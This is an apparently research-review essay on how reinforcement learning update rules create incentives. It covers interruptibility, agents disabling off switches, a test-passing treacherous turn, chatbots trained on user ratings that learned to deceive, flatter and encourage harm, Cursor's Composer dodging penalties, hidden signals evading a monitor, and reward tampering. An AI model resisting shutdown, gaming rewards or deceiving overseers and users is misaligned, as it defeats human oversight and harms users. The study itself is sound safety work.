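Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. When someone presses a red button, an interruption policy takes over and might move a robot away from a cliff. The probability that this takeover works has to start below 1, because an agent that always lost control in some situation could never learn what to do there. It then rises toward 1 during training.

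An agent is *safely interruptible* if the policy it follows when it isn't being interrupted still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such an agent learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to rely on them. Relying on them would be a problem for a self-driving car whose supervisor steers it back onto the road during training but won't be there afterwards.

Orseau and Armstrong compare Q-learning with another standard algorithm, Sarsa. Both keep a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which here includes later rewards, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. When an action brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′, both algorithms move its value toward a target:

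- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next

If a person interrupts the agent in the next state s′, Sarsa updates with the value of the interrupting action, so s′ looks worse. Q-learning updates with the value of the best action in s′, whether or not the agent gets to take it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. In their counterexample, an agent can earn 1 per step by using a state where people interrupt it, or 0.9 per step by staying out. With γ = 0.5 and interruptions at least half the time, using the state is worth less than 1.75 and staying out is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to stay out. Without interruptions, using the state would be worth 2. Q-learning learns that value despite the interruptions, so it keeps using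 the state.

A small change fixes Sarsa. In the modified version, called Safe Sarsa, the learner draws a′ from its own policy when it computes the target, even if someone else controls the next action.

Orseau and Armstrong also construct an idealised agent that eventually acts almost optimally, most of the time, in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, and prove that it can tolerate repeated interruptions without learning to prevent them. This is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently capable reward-seeking agent must resist being shut down. They leave open whether policy-search methods can easily have the same property. They also point out that people don't always want an agent to be indifferent to interruption. For example, a robot that shuts down at 2 a.m. every night should put its work in order beforehand.

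### Four objectives that stop agreeing

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this setting. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one function to the standard model. This function, P_A(a | π, s), gives the probability that the agent performs action a in state s when its own policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. The function can describe the effect of a human supervisor, a faulty motor or random noise. Because it can depend on the whole of π, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the agent in one situation before letting it act in another.

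When nobody modifies the agent's actions, the objectives below all lead to the same best policy. Otherwise they can differ:

| Objective | How the update values the next state s′ | Example | Where learning leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | No separate value; whole policies compete on total reward | Evolution strategies | The best policy given the overrides |
| Bellman optimality | The highest Q(s′, a′) | Q-learning | The best policy for a world without overrides |
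| Virtual policy value | Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the agent's own policy | Virtual Sarsa | The best policy for a world without overrides |
| Empirical policy value | Q(s′, a′), with a′ the action performed | Empirical Sarsa | A policy that allows for later overrides but not for one at the current step, if a solution exists |

Virtual Sarsa is essentially Safe Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. Evolution strategies try random variations of a policy and shift toward those that get the most reward, so they respond to anything that affects total reward, like the outer loops described earlier.

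Q-learning's update target is the reward plus the best value available in the next state. The reward and the next state depend on which action the agent performed, regardless of who chose it. P_A appears in neither part of the target, so the final values must satisfy the same equation as they would without overrides. Overrides can still affect which actions the agent gets to try. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning's values converge to the override-free ones with probability one, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The same holds for Virtual Sarsa if random exploration also fades out.

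Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but sometimes they don't. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one state and three actions. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again, with a discount of 0.9. A supervisor substitutes action 2 only if the policy is certain to choose action 3. For an agent that plans to take action 1, taking action 3 first is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so action 3 looks better. But once the agent always chooses action 3, the supervisor steps in and the value of action 3 falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. Action 1 then looks better again, so the learner can't settle, like the intensive-care predictor in the first section.

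### A corridor with an off switch

The following example is constructed for illustration. An agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, with a discount of 0.9, so a reward on the second step is worth 0.9 at the start. It can get there in three ways:

- It can go through a corridor, which takes two steps. Half the time, a supervisor replaces its second move with a stop, which ends the episode with no reward.
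- It can first step on a button that disables the supervisor's switch, then use the corridor. This takes three steps.
- It can take a four-step detour around the corridor.

| Route | Value under Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Value under Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, switch working | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Disable the switch, then corridor | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Detour | 0.729 | 0.729 |

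Inside the corridor, moving forward is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning uses the higher value, so it values entering the corridor at 0.9 × 1. Empirical Sarsa averages over what actually happens next, so it values entering at 0.9 × ½. The Q-learner therefore enters the corridor and lets the supervisor stop it, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disable the switch.

If the button were removed, Empirical Sarsa would still avoid interruption by taking the detour. It would leave the switch alone only if the supervisor stopped it less than 10% of the time, because disabling the switch reduces the corridor's value by a tenth.

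The Q-learner averages 0.45 when 0.81 is available, and more training won't change that because, like the honest forecasters, it has settled on a fixed point of its learning rule that isn't the optimum. It also has no incentive to protect the switch, so it would step on the button if the button lay on the shortest route.

All this holds only if the learner records the action it performed. If the supervisor replaces "forward" with "stop" but the learner's memory still lists "forward", the value of moving forward falls to 0.5, entering the corridor is worth 0.45, and the Q-learner disables the switch too.

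### A supervisor who checks a simulation first

Langlois and Everitt tested the four objectives in an environment where the supervisor judges the agent by its behavior in a simulation. The agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each case. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

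Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment:

| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

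The evolution strategy found what Langlois and Everitt call a kind of treacherous turn, in which the agent behaves well when tested so that it can misbehave in reality. Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid reality because it ended badly, but didn't learn that behaving well in the simulation would have prevented the abort. Q-learning kept choosing reality and getting −3. Because of how the programs broke ties, the Q-learner and both kinds of Sarsa started with the intended policy, which averages 1.8. Training then moved them to policies that earn less. Langlois and Everitt still consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

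Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can get around an override. It can move to states where overrides are less of a problem, by hiding or by disabling a switch. Or it can change its present action, or its policy as a whole, to avoid triggering the override. Reward maximisation encourages both. Empirical Sarsa's objective encourages only the first, and the other two objectives encourage neither. The second has occurred in practice. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people trained a filter to block dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

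### The same blindness extends to damage

Two further tests came from the small grid environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In the first, an agent loses a point per step as it walks to a goal worth 50 points. On the way it crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing it for the rest of the episode, unless it has pressed a button elsewhere. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses these environments, puts the direct route at 8 steps and the route via the button at 12. If the agent isn't frozen, these routes earn 42 and 38 points. A frozen agent loses 100 points over a full episode, so the direct route averages −29.

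In the second test, a flask of whisky stands between the agent and a gold coin worth 50 points. Drinking the whisky earns 5 points, but afterwards the agent moves at random 90% of the time. The agent should walk around the flask. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid and biased the random moves away from the coin.

| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
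| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Every learner got exactly one of the two right. (Virtual Sarsa was less steady on the off switch, where individual runs moved between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed.) The update treats a supervisor and a flask of whisky the same way, since both make the agent perform an action it didn't choose. An agent that ignores overrides therefore doesn't learn to avoid damaging itself. For example, if the corridor in the constructed example had, instead of a supervisor, a rough floor that jammed the robot's wheels half the time, Q-learning would still value the corridor at 0.9 and the robot would keep driving in.

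Designers can get the right behavior in both tests by choosing which action the learner records. For the off switch, it should record the action performed. For the whisky, it should record the action it chose, so that it treats the stumbling as part of the environment and assigns a lower value to being drunk. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the modification depends only on the policy's action probabilities in the current state. The designers also have to know in advance which modifications are supervision and which are damage.

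### On-policy and off-policy learning

Leike and colleagues explained such results by the difference between on-policy and off-policy methods. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy it is following, whereas Q-learning is off-policy and can learn about the best policy while following another.

The distinction between on-policy and off-policy methods doesn't explain Virtual Sarsa. Like other on-policy methods, it draws the next action from its current policy and never takes a maximum over actions, yet it reaches the same result as Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa could be said to stop being on-policy when somebody overrides the agent, since it no longer evaluates what the agent really does, but then "on-policy" just means that the update uses the action performed. The explanation would again depend on which action the update's target uses.

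An off-policy method can also respond to overrides. Many versions of Q-learning use multi-step returns, which add up the rewards actually received over several steps before applying the maximum. In the corridor, a two-step return for entering is 0.9 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.45, so this Q-learner would disable the switch. Leike and colleagues saw the same effect in the whisky test. With three-step returns, their off-policy agent quickly learned to avoid the flask, so they had to limit it to one-step returns.

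REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, behaved differently from the other learners when Langlois and Everitt tested it on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment mostly performed whichever actions the policy made unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices about evenly between the best two actions and earned −0.54, less than any of the others. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

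### Tests with neural networks

The convergence proofs assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Leike and colleagues had already compared two deep-learning agents in the original environments, using small networks trained for a million steps. A2C, a policy-gradient method that learns from the rewards of several steps at a time, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a form of deep Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, but only after they changed their code to record the action performed instead of the one Rainbow had proposed. Rainbow also drank the whisky, but avoided it when they replaced its update with Sarsa's. These results are averages over the best 15 of 20 runs.

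Later studies of more algorithms have mostly measured how well agents perform under supervision, not whether they resist it. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) trained five deep-learning agents to balance a pendulum and stabilise a simulated drone while a safety layer replaced any action it couldn't verify as safe. With this kind of replacement, recording the action performed made the agents worse on average. The effect was strongest for the policy-gradient method PPO, which assumes its data come from its current policy. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording the performed action only with off-policy methods, which makes the remedy that worked for Rainbow unattractive for PPO.

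In tests with flying agents, penalizing them each time the safety layer intervened gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. These agents couldn't disable the layer, so they could avoid the penalty only by flying safely. An agent that could disable the layer could also avoid the penalty by doing that.

Even without a switch, an agent can avoid interventions in ways nobody intended. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander whose supervisor stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. When trained only to avoid being stopped, the lander stayed away from the ground altogether. It landed when trained with the paper's own method, which also keeps the policy close to an earlier one that already encodes some knowledge of the task.

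A neural network with memory can be dangerous just after an interruption even if it has no incentive to resist one, a problem that the tables don't have. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones that a pilot or a safety system sometimes takes over. During a takeover, the network's memory kept updating on a flight path that the network hadn't chosen. When the network regained control, its memory held less usable information about the task, and the drone was more likely to collide. Three redesigned networks received information about the interruption, and the best of them cut these collisions by 74%.

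Another approach changes the reward instead of the update. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained deep reinforcement-learning agents in grid worlds with a reward designed to make them neutral about how long an episode lasts. The agents learned to choose almost at random between longer and shorter episodes, and to do their task nearly as well as possible in each. Such a method doesn't depend on which next action the update assumes, so it may suit policy gradients better than Q-learning's indifference does.

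## Do these effects appear in systems trained on people's reactions?

Models trained on people's reactions do learn to exploit them. Researchers have shown this in simulated recommenders and in language models trained with simulated users, and companies have reported it in products with real users. It is much less clear whether any of these products has learned to change its users, because none of the company reports described below compared users' preferences before and after.

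### Recommenders in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested their method for predicting preference shifts in a simulation where each user's taste is a direction, measured in degrees. An item engages a user more if its direction is close to the user's taste. All users start near 130°. Users with tastes near 80° or 270° choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users also drift toward tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy.

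One recommender learned to maximise immediate engagement and another long-run engagement. The table also gives the value of the items users chose, judged by their initial tastes and by the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by "random" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
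| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, and it shifted users' tastes into one small region. Judged by their original tastes, the items users chose had slightly negative value. The short-horizon recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

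In this simulation, users choose an item before their tastes change, so the short-horizon updates gave no credit for changing tastes. The shift in tastes was a side effect that appeared only in the end point. The long-horizon updates credited each recommendation with the engagement that followed, so both the updates and the best policy favoured influencing users' tastes. Because Carroll and colleagues compared finished recommenders, their figures show the effect of assigning credit over a longer horizon, but not how the behaviour developed during training.

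The penalty favours choices that also look good by the other two standards. It reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%. A recommender trained only on the learned model of users did nearly as well when tested on the "real" simulated users, with a total of 15.5 across the three measures instead of 16.1. The learned model overestimated how well the unpenalised recommender would do, but it still ranked the penalised one higher.

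Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and they expect real users' preferences to change in more complex ways. The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not how often it happens.

### How the horizon changes the incentive

A longer horizon can also make influence less attractive. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose reward function changes with their beliefs, emotions and preferences. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the reward function develop differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. This definition covers only optimal policies, so it doesn't show what a particular learning rule's updates reward during training.

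In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially values this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values it at +100. If the AI maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, showing him conspiracy theories doesn't increase the total over two steps, but over three or more, the optimal policy is to show them every time. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a person has two possible reward functions and can't change back, and the changed person would give higher ratings on average, then changing them is optimal over a long enough horizon.

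Clickbait, by contrast, gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less, so it is optimal over one step but not over many. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The horizon also limits what an agent can discover, since an agent trained with a three-step horizon can't learn a form of manipulation that takes five steps.

The incentive also depends on when people give their ratings. If Bob rates the conspiracy theories after they have changed him, he gives +100 immediately, and showing him the theories is optimal even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, where annotators judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can get a higher rating by persuading the reader within one answer, even if it gets no credit for later conversations. Because the answer affects the person who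 scores it, a policy gradient contains a steering term even when training treats each answer separately.

Letting a different version of the person judge doesn't solve the problem. If the AI always uses the person's initial reward function and Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, even if he later changes his mind. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and the same AI pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. A stricter objective accepts only policies that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as inaction, but for Bob this leaves only inaction. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

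### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users. Training repeated three steps:

1. The current model holds many conversations.
2. The simulated users' reactions mark some conversations as especially good or bad, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
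3. An algorithm called KTO makes the good responses more likely and the bad ones less likely.

The model had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the tests at the start. Within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings:

- In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
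- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks.
- In political conversations, it agreed strongly with users' views, however extreme.

Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and to behave properly with everyone else.

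Such a small minority can have this effect because the model can tell its members apart from other users. Suppose harmful encouragement scores +1 with exploitable users and −1 with everyone else. If the model couldn't distinguish the two groups, the average score would be −0.96 and training would discourage the behaviour. But the users' messages contained clues about their personalities, so the model could learn to respond differently to each group. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its responses.

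The attempted remedies had limited success. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples, but none worked best in every setting. In the booking task, one filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political conversations, the model became consistently harmful even though the filter left it only borderline cases to learn from.

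Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model's scores were the same as the original's.

In the therapy and political settings, each conversation had only one answer, so each update depended on that answer's own rating. The harmful answers appeared early and remained when the ratings levelled off, so both the updates and the end point favoured them. But the users already wanted these answers, so the model could get good ratings without changing them. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to users.

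The advice setting comes closer to rewarding influence. Simulated users who tried the harmful activity enjoyed it and gave better ratings later in the conversation. Training summed the ratings across the conversation, so the first message got credit for changing what the user did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic. To measure how much the later rating mattered, they would need to train a model that got credit only for the immediate rating of each message. They tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with conversations of one or two steps.

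None of these experiments used real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead people about factual and programming questions.

### Products trained on real users

The sycophantic GPT-4o update passed A/B tests. Its sycophancy probably came from the training reward, to which OpenAI had added users' ratings. That reward combines several signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal.

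Suppose, using invented numbers, that flattery loses 2 points on the primary signal and gains 3 on users' ratings. If the ratings count for 30% of the reward, flattery loses 0.5 points overall. If they count for 50%, it gains 0.5. A moderate change in the weights can therefore switch the updates from penalizing flattery to rewarding it, even if neither signal changes.

OpenAI's other checks didn't stop the release either. The results of its offline tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. The safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. Expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

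Since a rating applies to a particular answer, the new signal may well have rewarded flattery at each update. But OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, or describe how the behaviour developed during training, so we can't tell whether further training would have increased the flattery or removed it.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would help if people eventually tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But if they come to depend on it, the change could reward the chatbot for making them dependent.

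Other developers have also found that a single reaction is a poor target. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Over ten past updates, its predictions correlated with the real rate at 0.95. The paper still advises combining the reward model with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it mainly captures positive tone. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour after different delays, which helps engineers identify and penalise whatever the model is exploiting.

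*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the explicit goal of increasing engagement. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch did so in week-long A/B tests, with gains of up to 19.4% in use per active user. But Meta's main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because the data on users' reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering. The team tried five reactions and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. It used these only to select training examples, and says that how best to use such reactions in reinforcement learning is an open question.

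The annotators' preferences could also mislead training. The reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, well above the usual 50–65%, but on only 43.7% of internal prompts. Use per active user fell by 2.9%, and the chatbot had started to overuse emojis. The team now treats unusually high win rates as a warning and aims for about 60%.

Meta's reinforcement learning trained one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation fixed, so its updates didn't directly reward getting people to come back. The A/B tests could reward this if users stayed with the same version all week. The reported gains don't show whether users had changed or just had better conversations.

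The most direct evidence of a deployed model exploiting its feedback comes from the coding tool Cursor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, users kept 2.3% more of the model's edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned two ways to avoid bad scores.

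The first involved tool calls, which are commands the model issues to, for example, read a file. The training system discarded any example with a broken call. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. If discarded examples produce no update, then no update directly rewarded a broken call. But penalties for failed attempts make valid calls less likely, and with a softmax policy this makes broken calls relatively more likely. The engineers fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

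In the second case, Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues report that the incentive never reversed, so the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they hadn't changed the reward. So both the updates and the end point favoured this behaviour. Their monitoring of the editing rate is better evidence on this question than OpenAI's account.

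Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulated tests, because people who want working code complain when they don't get it. That argument is less reassuring about flattery, since the people it works on are pleased with the result. Neither of Composer's tricks required changing what users wanted.

### Crediting one step at a time

MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", changes how updates assign credit over several steps. An ordinary policy gradient multiplies ∇log π(aᵢ|sᵢ), the direction that makes action aᵢ more likely, by the sum of that step's reward and all later rewards:

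rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA reinforces each action according to rᵢ + Aᵢ, where rᵢ is the immediate reward and Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards, but the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

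Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two-step tasks.

In the programming experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for correctness, but not for thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which let poor code pass. The model trained with MONA got a lower recorded reward but wrote better code, as measured by separate high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. The model tried trivial tests during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced them. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference must come from ordinary training crediting the tests with the code's later score.

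In the loan experiment, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the correct decision matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality through its tone. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The monitor almost never noticed, and the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. In five runs, the model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality didn't affect its performance.

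Here too, both the updates and the end point favoured the trick under ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues also saw it develop. The model first learned a version that required little coordination between the two steps, and later a better one in which the summary and the decision depended on each other.

The third experiment used a small grid where an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. With a long horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. With a one-step horizon and good approval, it pushed in one box and stopped. The main version of this experiment calculated the best policy directly, so it shows where learning would end up but not whether individual updates would reward blocking the camera.

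The approval must not depend on what actually happens. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and checking the resulting decision. The hidden signals returned, even though training still credited only one step. Training no longer rewarded the agent for coordinating with its future self, but it could reward coordinating with the frozen copy. Decoupled approval breaks a similar link by using a separately drawn action, whereas MONA relies on an overseer who judges the plan in advance.

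MONA can also make a system less capable. An agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. In the grid experiment, the agent needed a longer horizon to do its task well when approval was unreliable. Engineers can choose a horizon between one step and the full task, but longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

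MONA doesn't help when the harmful behaviour is rewarded within a single step. It would not have stopped Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot from encouraging drug use, or GPT-4o from flattering its users, if the same ratings had supplied the reward. It could help in the advice setting, where a later rating rewarded the first message, but only if the approval came from someone other than the user the chatbot was persuading.

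## Do the incentives of the update carry over to the trained model?

Methods such as MONA and decoupled approval control which behaviour each update rewards, but not what else the update changes in the network or how the finished model acts in situations that never arose in training. A model that aims to be accurate and one that aims for a low recorded loss can give the same answer to every training question, and so earn the same score. They behave differently only where those aims call for different actions. We can therefore work out from the learning rule which behaviour training favours, but usually not which of several possible goals will produce it.

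### A model that aims for a low loss

Demski argues that supervised learning does little to reinforce manipulation, but this argument leaves room for inner optimisers, which are trained networks that themselves search for actions that serve some goal. In the argument, parasites share the benefit of manipulation without its cost. They would struggle to exploit an inner optimiser's strategy because they lack the necessary information, so the optimiser would get most of the credit. *Partial Agency* adds that an inner optimiser could give short-sighted answers throughout training and still have long-term goals.

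Wei Dai's 2019 objection concerned a network of this kind, whose goal is a low number in the memory location where the computer records the loss. On almost every question, the easiest way to get a low number is to answer well, so training favours this network as much as one whose goal is accuracy. Dai expected trouble once the network had a good enough model of the computer to overwrite the number, particularly if better answers could not reduce the loss further. The network could do this even if no earlier update had rewarded it.

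Evan Hubinger replied that training tends to find goals that are simple, quick to compute and easy to define in terms of the network's inputs. Evolution, for example, gave animals an aversion to pain, which they sense directly, rather than the goal of spreading their DNA, which they could pursue only with a complicated understanding of the world. A goal about a memory location is more like spreading DNA, so he expected that models with simple goals would almost never tamper. A deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later, might tamper, but he treated that as a separate problem.

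Dai answered that a simpler goal would sometimes lead to worse answers, so a goal tied to the recorded loss should eventually replace it if the training data were diverse enough and training continued for long enough. Suppose 2% of the recorded answers are wrong. A model that always gives the true answer matches 98% of them, while one that predicts the recorded answers can match more, but only if the mistakes follow a predictable pattern.

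Another commenter described how a model's goal might shift after training. A system that starts out aiming for accurate answers may notice that the accurate answer always matches a certain value in memory. If it keeps revising its picture of the world, its goal could shift partly or wholly to that value.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Hubinger's argument concerns which goals training is likely to find, while Dai's concerns where training would lead if it went on long enough. Demski drew a similar distinction elsewhere in the discussion, saying that manipulative models may be common in practice because they are simpler, even if training would eventually eliminate them. Nobody in the exchange had experiments that could show how strongly training favours simple goals over slightly more accurate ones.

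### Does reinforcement learning produce agents that seek reward?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that "maximising reward" is a common but poor description of what agents trained by reinforcement learning do. In a policy gradient, the reward multiplies ∇log π, so it determines how strongly an update reinforces what the network just did, and the network doesn't need to represent the reward.

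Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations behind that action, which probably concern rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it. A robot that aims to tidy up has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing and lead to less tidying in future.

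In response to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours approaching red objects just as much as seeking reward. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but few people make that their aim. Theorems about convergence to the highest reward require the agent to keep trying every action, and a real agent may never try the button, so they don't settle the matter either.

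Turner accepts that if the agent presses the button early in training, the updates may reinforce pressing it, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict the consequences. In the three-action example, the agent tampered 5% of the time from the start, so the updates could make tampering the dominant action without giving the agent any goal concerning reward.

The most serious criticism is that real rewards never match the task exactly. An agent that understands its training well enough to predict what will earn reward earns slightly more than one that simply does the task, and gradient training favours whatever earns more. Small errors in the reward turn up in ordinary training, so this can happen even if the agent never discovers a reward button. Critics also consider humans weak evidence, since much besides reward learning shapes human brains.

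Defenders reply that an agent might avoid situations where the reward doesn't match the task, as people avoid addictive drugs to keep their present values. But that works only if such situations are rare and easy to recognise. An agent can't avoid small errors in the reward that occur throughout its normal work.

A small advantage may still take a long time to matter. Suppose a grader makes predictable mistakes on 2% of tasks, so predicting the grader earns 1 on average and doing the task correctly earns 0.98. If the agent chooses between these two policies with the softmax rule used earlier, at the same learning rate of 0.1, the probability of predicting the grader takes about 250,000 updates to rise from 0.1% to 50%. The expected updates favour predicting the grader and eventually lead to it, but engineers might stop training long before the probability reaches 50%. A real network doesn't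 choose between two separate policies, so it could change much faster or more slowly.

In 2023, Turner limited the essay's scope to model-free policy gradients, which include REINFORCE and PPO. An agent that plans by predicting its future rewards is different, since it chooses actions for the reward it expects from them. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show how broad that range is.

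### Cheating on a task and seeking reward

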